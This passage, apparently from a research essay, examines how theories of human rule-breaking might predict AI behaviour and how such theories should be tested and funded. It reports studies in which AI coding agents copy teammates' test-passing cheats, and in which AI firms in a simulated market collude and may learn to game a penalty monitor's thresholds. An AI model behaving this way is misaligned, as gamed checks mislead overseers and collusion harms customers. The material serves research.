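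*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) contains the clearest prediction made in advance. Psychologists have found that people break rules more readily when they see that others have. In a Dutch experiment published in 2008, 69% of cyclists dropped a flyer on the ground when a nearby wall was covered in graffiti, compared with 33% when the wall was clean. Vaid reasoned that because models learn from human text and approval, agents should copy a teammate's cheating if the team accepts it. Before each of 17 experiments, which used 20,111 agents in total, Vaid committed in writing to the design, the analysis and a range for the expected result.

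Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer. The agents were told not to cheat and to report any test that made the task impossible. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The effect appeared in all five OpenAI models and in two smaller open models.

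As Vaid had predicted, the label affected how many agents cheated. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but only 68% did so when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Rejection gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

One remedy for conformity in people, an ally who dissents from the group, partly worked on AI agents. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group had unanimously given a wrong answer. People made about a quarter as many errors when one ally gave the right answer. In Vaid's teams, a warning from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 to 18 cases out of 84. But when the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after the warning. The warning also named the faulty test and repeated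 the rule, so it gave the agents information as well as an ally.

Vaid acknowledges a simpler explanation, that agents learned from the record how to pass a test that honest work couldn't pass. Some of the results support this. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no further difference. The evidence for permission doesn't clearly involve a group either. Of 68 lone agents who read that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, though they had no teammates to imitate. They may have concluded that the person who set the task cared only about the tests. To separate the effect of approval from that of know-how, researchers could show agents an accepted cheat that works only on a different problem.

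Cheating carried over to new problems less than one might expect from the study with the flyers. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent continued from written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

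Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. This counts against any theory in which approval spreads cheating among agents in general. In another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the difference between companies' models isn't fixed. If training can remove or restore the effect, forecasting it requires knowing about the model as well as the team.

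### Rules with an "or else"

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing the design of human institutions to govern groups of AI agents from outside, with public rules, a program that watches for violations, and automatic penalties. The format for its rules comes from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. In this format, a norm specifies who must do what and when, and a rule adds a penalty for those who don't. On this view, telling a model not to collude gives it only a norm, because it specifies no penalty.

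In Crawford and Ostrom's account, people also obey because of moral commitment, emotion or reputation. Pierucci and colleagues think AI systems may have no reliable equivalent of these motives, so their version leaves them out and relies entirely on formal penalties, which is a large change to the human theory. When some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents began to treat the fine as a price. If AI agents obey only because of penalties, fines shouldn't backfire in this way. But 93% of Vaid's lone agents didn't cheat even though the task set no penalty for cheating, so penalties may not be the only reason they obey. An experiment could add a small fine and see whether more of them cheat.

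Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, tested the idea in a simulated market. Two AI firms repeatedly chose how much to make of two products, and prices fell as supply rose. Earlier research had found that such firms tend to divide the market, each taking one product. The penalties should deter this if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit per round from dividing the market, $p$ is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and $S$ is the penalty's expected cost. If dividing the market earns an extra $100 and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to cost at least $400. This is the same reasoning as in Becker's theory of crime.

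The researchers ran each version of the market 90 times and rated collusion from 0 to 4.

| | No rule | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The researchers had predicted that a written ban would do little and that penalties would work, and both predictions held. They had tried several sets of rules in earlier runs and kept the one that worked best, but the results in the table come from new runs done after they had settled on the design.

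The remedy seems to have carried over, but the outcome measure makes its success hard to judge. The monitoring program based its penalties partly on how concentrated each market was and how far each firm specialised in one product, and the collusion rating used the same two measurements. Firms could therefore improve their rating by avoiding whatever the program detected, even if they kept prices high in some other way. Profits fell, but an unknown part of that fall came from the fines. The prices customers paid would have been a better test. The paper also warns that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

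The firms under penalties also got a notice of their current status every round, while those under the written ban got the same text each time. Some of the improvement may have come from this feedback. Researchers could test this by sending one group the notices without the fines.

Pierucci and colleagues also plan to move a set of rules into new domains, next credit markets and the spread of fake news, and measure how much of its effect disappears. Few proposals in this area include a test of where an idea stops working. However, the design leaves a lot of room for adjustment, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect to keep the ladder of warnings, fines and suspensions but adapt the detection for each domain. Researchers should adapt it before seeing any results from the new domain, or a success might reflect the new detector more than the old rules. Moving the rules from one AI market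 to another also doesn't show whether findings about people predict what AI systems do. To test that, researchers could have human volunteers play the same market game under the same fines, then use the drop in their collusion to forecast the drop for AI firms.

### Shared structure or human text?

Even where AI systems behave like people, they might do so for two very different reasons. For example, a language model that does one part of a large job might neglect the whole because any person or program in that position is likely to, or because it learned from a huge amount of text by and about people who did.

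Human research could help us forecast AI behaviour in both cases, but only the first would support a common theory. If the resemblance exists only because AI systems learned from human text, it might disappear when developers change the training data, and we could infer nothing from it about systems that never learned from text.

Models' training data also includes accounts of the famous experiments. For example, *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reruns the bystander experiment on language-model agents with groups of two, three and six, but a model may well have learned the expected result in training.

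In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) controlled for this by running classic experiments on language models with and without naming the experiment, and with either the textbook material or invented material of the same structure. In Asch's original experiment, people gave in to the wrong majority about a third of the time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never did so when the task looked routine. When the instructions said the task was a replication of Asch's experiment, it gave in 83.3% of the time with the original lines and 39.2% with invented symbols. Two Llama models almost never gave in, whether or not the experiment was named.

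When Bose also told the larger Llama model to be warm and cooperative and named the experiment, the model gave in 46.2% of the time with the original lines but only 3.8% with the invented symbols. This suggests that it was recalling the textbook result. Bose is cautious about calling this recognition, because naming the experiment might also hint at what to do.

Recognition is a less likely explanation for the AI teams, since a program for sepsis patients doesn't look much like a seizure over an intercom. But Bose's results make Vaid's harder to explain by conformity alone. Agents in the unnamed Asch task lost nothing by giving the right answer, and they ignored the majority. Vaid's agents copied one another when cheating was the only way to pass. Models seem to follow the group much more when it has found something they need.

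Bose's control can't rule out that a model may behave as people usually do in the text it learned from, even when it doesn't recognise a particular experiment. The most direct way to exclude this is to test agents that have never learned from text, as economists have already done for collusion. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs, which learned only from their own profits, came to charge more than competing firms would. The programs also punished a rival that cut its price, then returned to high prices. This makes collusion the best case for a shared structure, though Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite later work suggesting that some such results come from programs that didn't explore enough alternatives.

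The same control gave a different result in the traffic game, where Ezaki and colleagues compared their language-model agents with simple learners that chose roads by past travel times. Publishing the previous day's travel times made the language models divide more evenly between the roads and the simple learners less evenly. Both played the same game, so its structure alone can't have determined the result.

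It would be hard to build a team of AI programmers that had never read human text, but developers could change what the models read. In 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model on documents that discussed reward hacking, without showing how to do it, could change how often the model cheated. Researchers could similarly train one copy of a model on invented studies in which people take more responsibility in larger groups, and another on studies in which they take less. If the two copies then behaved differently in otherwise identical teams, the text would explain at least part of the effect. If both neglected the whole program equally, the division of work would be a better explanation.

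## How should a proposed common theory be tested?

Researchers who compare AI systems with people have often chosen the human finding, the measure or the explanation after seeing their results, as Srinivasan and colleagues did with diffusion of responsibility. Researchers can avoid this by making these choices in advance, and funders can ask to see them in grant applications.

An invented theory will show what this involves. It holds that proxies fail along the same curve in schools, call centres and the training of language models:

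$$y = \alpha x - \beta x^2$$

Here $x$ is the rise in the proxy and $y$ the rise in the goal, each in standard deviations of the starting scores. $\alpha$ is the share of the proxy's earliest rise that carries over to the goal, and $\beta$ controls how quickly further increases in the proxy begin to do harm. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the goal improves by 0.5 when the proxy has risen by 1. The gain peaks at 0.9 when the proxy has risen by 3 and falls back to zero when it has risen by 6.

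### Fix the meanings first

The researcher should first write down what counts as the goal, the proxy and the agents in each domain, and how to measure them. In a call centre, the agents are the staff, the proxy might be calls closed per hour, and the goal might be the share of customers who don't have to ring again. If nobody fixes the goal in advance, a supporter of the theory can rescue a failed forecast by choosing a different goal, as a biologist can with the peacock's tail.

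In psychology, the jingle fallacy is the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. For example, many people have used "anxiety" for both anxiety and fear, although the two have partly different causes. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* proposes using language models to compare definitions and find such confusions. That could quickly show that an economist and an AI researcher mean different things by "agent". Even if their definitions matched, we would still have to check that the things they measure behave alike.

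Psychologists make that check by testing for measurement invariance, which means that a scale measures the same thing in different groups. They often model a person's answer to question $i$ as

$$s_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ is the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\tau_i$ is the answer expected when the trait is at zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Full invariance requires all of these to work the same way in both groups, while a weaker form, metric invariance, requires only the same $\lambda_i$. Two thermometers have metric invariance if one always reads three degrees too high. They agree about how much the room has warmed up but not about its temperature.

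*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that before researchers compare people's scores with language models' scores, they must show that the test measures the same thing in both, a property called invariance. The evidence so far suggests that it doesn't. Someone who agrees with "I am tidy" will usually disagree with "I am messy", so people's answers to oppositely worded questions are negatively correlated. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models and found correlations between +0.61 and +0.81, compared with −0.69 to −0.82 for people. Habits of answering, such as agreeing with everything, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9% to 16% in people's.

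A questionnaire can fail while appearing to work. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that a model's answers can be highly consistent even when they lack the structure found in people's answers. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and some correlations were negative.

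Schools and reward models have no questionnaire in common, so researchers would have to adapt the check. They could measure the goal in several ways in each domain and see whether those measures move together as the theory predicts. Dividing the results in each domain by their standard deviation would put them on one scale but wouldn't make them mean the same thing, because a standard deviation among schools depends on how unequal the schools are, while one among a model's answers depends on how varied the answers are.

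Requiring full invariance would probably be too strict. GYROval uses an index of human values that fails this test across countries, and the index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the strict requirement. It is sensible to require only as much invariance as the comparison needs. The invented theory is about changes, so it needs something like metric invariance, but starting levels can differ.

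### Say what would count against the theory

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that most theories in his field made predictions too safe to be worth testing. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he imagines a theory of the climate. If it predicts that some rain will fall in April, we learn nothing when rain falls. If it correctly predicts rain on exactly seven days, we might be slightly impressed, and if it also gets the dates right, we should take it seriously. There are about two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty, so a worthless theory would hardly ever pick the right ones.

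Predicting that the goal will improve less than the proxy tests a theory little, because that would probably happen even if the theory were wrong. The curve gives a more precise prediction. With the values above, it predicts that when a reward rises by 2, human ratings of the answers will rise by 0.8. If the rise in ratings could plausibly have been anything from −1 to 2, a forecast of 0.7 to 0.9 rules out 93% of that range.

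Meehl (1967) noticed that vague predictions get easier to confirm as research improves. Suppose a psychologist predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ a little, so a precise enough study will detect a difference, and even a worthless theory will get the direction right about half the time. When a physicist predicts a number, better instruments make the test harder because they reveal smaller errors in the theory. With enough data, a cross-domain framework that predicts only directions could collect a long list of successes even if it were worthless.

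Researchers can publish their forecasts and planned analysis before collecting the data, as Vaid did for the experiments on cheating. This practice, called preregistration, stops them from later changing what counts as success, but it doesn't make a vague forecast easier to prove wrong.

Forecasts also depend on side assumptions. Meehl observes that when a forecast fails, a theorist can always blame the measuring instrument or the way the experiment was run. In the school example, the researcher assumes that pupils try equally hard on the official exam and the trusted test. If they try less hard on the trusted test, the gap between the two scores will look too large. Researchers should therefore test such assumptions separately and say beforehand which result would count against the curve itself.

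### Carry a number into a new domain

Meehl's own work includes a good example of a number carried from one group to another. He conjectured that a single dominant gene predisposes people to schizophrenia. Suppose some sign on a psychological test appears in 80% of carriers and 10% of everyone else. If half of patients' parents are carriers, the sign should appear in

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

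or 45% of the parents. Geneticists have since found that a great many genes contribute to schizophrenia, so the conjecture was wrong. But it made a forecast about parents from rates measured in other people, and parents could have contradicted it.

A common theory of proxies should do the same. Researchers would estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from schools and call centres, then use those fixed values to forecast the results for reward models. They could also test whether the theory predicts the effect of an intervention in a new setting. If adding an unpredictable second exam doubles $\alpha$ in schools, the theory might imply that adding a second reward model will double it in training.

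The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a research programme by its sequence of theories, and called it progressive if the later theories predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true. In a degenerating programme, theorists either predict nothing new or keep getting it wrong, and then explain the facts afterwards. One of his main examples of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return.

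Most facts about schools and companies are already known, so a strict reading of novelty would give a common theory no credit for explaining them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos later accepted an amendment by Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as novel if nobody devised the theory's core to explain it. Zahar had in mind a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it.

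By this standard, a theorist who worked only from reward models would deserve credit for predicting Kentucky's test scores from the 1990s. But it would be hard to prove that the theorist hadn't had such cases in mind, because stories about exams and rat tails are what make people think of a common theory. It is therefore safer to test the theory's predictions on data that don't exist yet.

### Compare it with its rivals

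A forecast can look impressive only because nobody has compared it with a good alternative, as happened when Jørgensen and colleagues predicted pollution in simulated countries. The invented theory needs to be compared with at least two alternatives. One is the best specialist theory, which for reward models might be a curve fitted to earlier reward models. The other uses the same equation but lets each domain have its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

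Suppose researchers have 300 observations, 100 from each domain. Separate curves use six parameters and a common curve uses two. The separate curves will always fit at least as well, since they could all take the common values, so the comparison has to charge for the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of observations, and $L$ is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. A lower BIC is better. The separate curves pay an extra

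$$4 \ln 300 \approx 22.8$$

so they win only if they raise $\ln L$ by more than 11.4. In other words, they have to make the data more than 90,000 times as probable.

The domains might instead share $\beta$ but each have their own $\alpha$, an intermediate model with four parameters. The table gives three possible results, with each BIC relative to that of the common curve.

| | Common curve | Shared $\beta$, separate $\alpha$ | Separate curves |
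|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 0 | +7.4 | +10.8 |
| Result B | 0 | −24.6 | −17.2 |
| Result C | 0 | −6.6 | −37.2 |

Result A supports the common curve. A developer could then use the school data to forecast the curve for a new reward model before training anything against it.

In result B, the compromise fits best. The domains differ in how much of the early improvement is real ($\alpha$), but the damage grows at the same rate in all of them ($\beta$). A developer would therefore need a few training runs to estimate $\alpha$ but could use the $\beta$ measured in the schools. Similarly, physicists have to measure each fluid's critical temperature but can look up the critical exponent, because fluids share it.

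Result C favours separate curves. The equation may still be a convenient summary, but numbers from schools would mislead a developer.

The researchers should choose the criterion in advance, because result A depends on it, and someone free to choose afterwards could report either answer. In result A, the separate curves raised $\ln L$ by 6. An ordinary significance test would reject the common curve, with a p-value of about 0.02. The separate curves would also score better by 4 points on the Akaike information criterion, which has a penalty of only 2 per parameter.

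Noise can also produce result A. If the measurements are noisy enough, separate curves will hardly improve the fit even when the domains are very different. Researchers can check for this by generating artificial data in which the curves differ by an amount that would matter to a developer. If BIC detects the difference in only three out of ten artificial data sets, result A is weak evidence that the domains share a curve.

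The count of 300 observations may also be misleading, because classes in one school share a head teacher and training runs often share a starting model. If the data contain only as much information as 30 independent observations, the threshold falls from 11.4 to 6.8, and the original analysis will have exaggerated the differences in fit.

### A common curve without a common cause

Even a clear win for the common curve wouldn't show that proxies fail for the same reason everywhere. Like the pendulum and the circuit, schools and reward models could follow the same equation through different mechanisms. Selecting on a measure that is half noise could also give both an $\alpha$ near 0.5.

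Researchers looking for a common cause have to change the supposed cause. Suppose that cause is the availability of easy ways to raise the proxy. An education ministry could make drilling less useful by varying the exam's format, and a laboratory could make flattery less useful by training a reward model to ignore it. The researchers would measure how much more effort the easy method took after each change, use the school results to forecast the effect on the laboratory's curve, and then run the laboratory experiment. If both curves shifted by the forecast amount, noise alone would look like a much weaker explanation.

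A test should also include cases where the theory predicts no effect. In the invented theory, a proxy gets worse because people reward or select on it, so it should not get worse if it is a test with no consequences, or a reward model that scores answers but isn't used in training. If the same curve fits these cases equally well, it must describe something else. Auld and Grootendorst showed how much a few such cases can reveal when they found that milk passed a test for addiction. Emergency waiting times would be another good case if the theory predicts that a proxy should hold up when it is itself part of the goal.

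### Score the result

Counting a theory's successes and failures is a poor way to test it. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) identifies ten influences that distort the record of weak predictions. These influences are usually large, push in different directions and vary from study to study by unknown amounts. A theory with ten studies in its favour and three against it could therefore be good or bad.

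Selten's score would correct for the range of outcomes the theory allowed, and Myrvold's measure would show whether findings in one domain were informative about another. A funder may find it easier to ask how many AI experiments the institutional data could replace. Suppose a specialist model based on 10 training runs forecasts new runs with a typical error of 0.20, and adding institutional data from schools and call centres reduces this to 0.15. If the error falls with the square root of the number of runs, the specialist model would have needed about 18 runs to reach 0.15 without the institutional data, so the data replaced about eight runs. At £5,000 a run, that is about £40,000, which the funder can compare with the cost of collecting the data. If adding the data makes the forecasts worse, the data have negative value for this purpose.

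### When strict tests come too early

Young theories often can't pass tests like these, and some later turn out to be right. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend put this problem to Lakatos as a dilemma. If grant-givers stop funding degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. If they keep funding them, it isn't clear what the label "degenerating" is for. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising anyone what to do about them.

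For example, in 1974 Peter Urbach, one of Lakatos's collaborators, argued that the research programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations, which heredity couldn't explain. A funder who had followed Urbach's verdict would have dropped the environmental programme before Flynn published its best evidence.

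A shared vocabulary can also be useful before anyone has a common theory, because it helps people find methods in other fields. For example, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, points to a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything an employee could do. The bank faced this problem when its cleverer manager found a third activity.

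Suppose the employer knows of one way to work, which produces 100 and costs the employee 16 in effort. If the employee gets 40% of output, working this way leaves them with 24. They will switch to an unknown method only if it leaves them at least as well off, which requires an average output of at least 60. The employer keeps the other 60% of output, so it is guaranteed an average of at least 36, whatever the employee discovers. Carroll shows that no other kind of contract gives a better guarantee.

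The theorem assumes that no available action could do the employer severe harm. Suppose pay can't fall below zero, and the employee finds a gamble that requires no effort and is equally likely to produce 200 or lose 10,000. The employee expects to earn 40 from the gamble and takes it, and the employer risks ruin. AISI points out that we can't exclude such actions for AI, and asks whether researchers can find the best contract without that assumption. Searching under "principal" and "agent" led to a precise research question, even though the original result doesn't carry over.

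These are good reasons to fund early work, but they don't justify funding it indefinitely or on the same scale as a theory with a record of success. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* quotes Meehl's view that a theory deserves to be defended when it has already had strong successes, which he compared to having money in the bank. A new theory has no such record, so its first grant should be small. Meehl also accepted that many theories can't yet predict exact numbers, and recommended that they predict ranges, orderings or the shapes of curves instead. A funder could use predictions of this kind as milestones.

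| By | What to ask for | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | Two people working separately identify the same goal, proxy and agents in most of 40 unfamiliar cases | They can't agree, or the theory excludes nothing |
| One year | A published forecast of the order in which five reward models will start to do harm | The order is no better than chance |
| Three years | Numbers or a remedy carried into a held-out domain and compared with a specialist theory | The other domain's data don't improve the forecast |

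The second milestone doesn't require an exact curve, but guessing would put all five in the right order only one time in 120. A programme that misses a milestone could apply again with new evidence, and might recover as the environmental account of IQ did.

### What funders ask for now

Current funders want some of this. The Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI launched in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. The fund encourages collaboration between disciplines where this makes the research more useful, and pays grantees monthly after they report on their milestones. It is closed to applications and unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

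When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to an independent AI alignment research fund in February 2026, it said that independent teams should explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences comes closer to asking for a test of the theory itself. In its 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, it compares misalignment with principal-agent problems and incomplete contracts, but asks when "goal" is the right concept for predicting a system's behaviour. It also asks what would falsify the claim that a method of evaluating AI is reliable enough to use.

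In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for research on groups of AI agents, with up to $10 million in funding. The call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is stricter about borrowed ideas. It excludes proposals that simply apply human reputation systems to AI agents without addressing differences such as agents' ability to be copied. It also excludes purely conceptual work and toy systems. It invites definitions of collective agency that researchers can apply in realistic settings, and says that some existing definitions would require too many observations and interventions to use.

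The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* also asks for proposals that can produce generalisable insights, and offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects. That would comfortably pay for the first two milestones. However, a project that spent its first three months on definitions would need to plan its experiments from the start, because purely conceptual work is banned.

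AISI's five criteria and the selection criteria for the multi-agent call don't require applicants to name the specialist theory they expect to beat, or a case in which their own theory predicts no effect. Both questions could be added to the existing forms, and an applicant who couldn't answer them would probably be better suited to the smaller grant.
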